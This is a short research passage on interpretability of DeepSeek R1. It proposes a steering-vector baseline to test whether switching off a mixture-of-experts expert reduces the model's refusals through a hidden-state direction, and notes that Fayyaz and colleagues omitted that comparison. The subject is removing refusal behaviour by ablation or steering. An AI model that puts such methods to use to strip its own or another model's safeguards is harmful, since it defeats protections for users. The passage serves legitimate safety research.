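Researchers could use a steering vector to test whether switching off an expert reduces refusals only because it shifts the hidden state in a particular direction, which a comparison with random experts cannot show. Switching off an expert changes the layer's output by some vector for each token. Researchers could average those vectors and add the result to the hidden state while leaving every expert on. If R1 then stopped refusing just as often, the direction of the shift would explain the effect, and many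 other parts of the network might be able to produce it. If the fixed vector did much less, the expert's response to each token would matter. Fayyaz and colleagues did not include a steering-vector baseline, and nobody seems to have run this comparison on R1, although Goodfire's experiments show that researchers can steer the full model through its hidden states.
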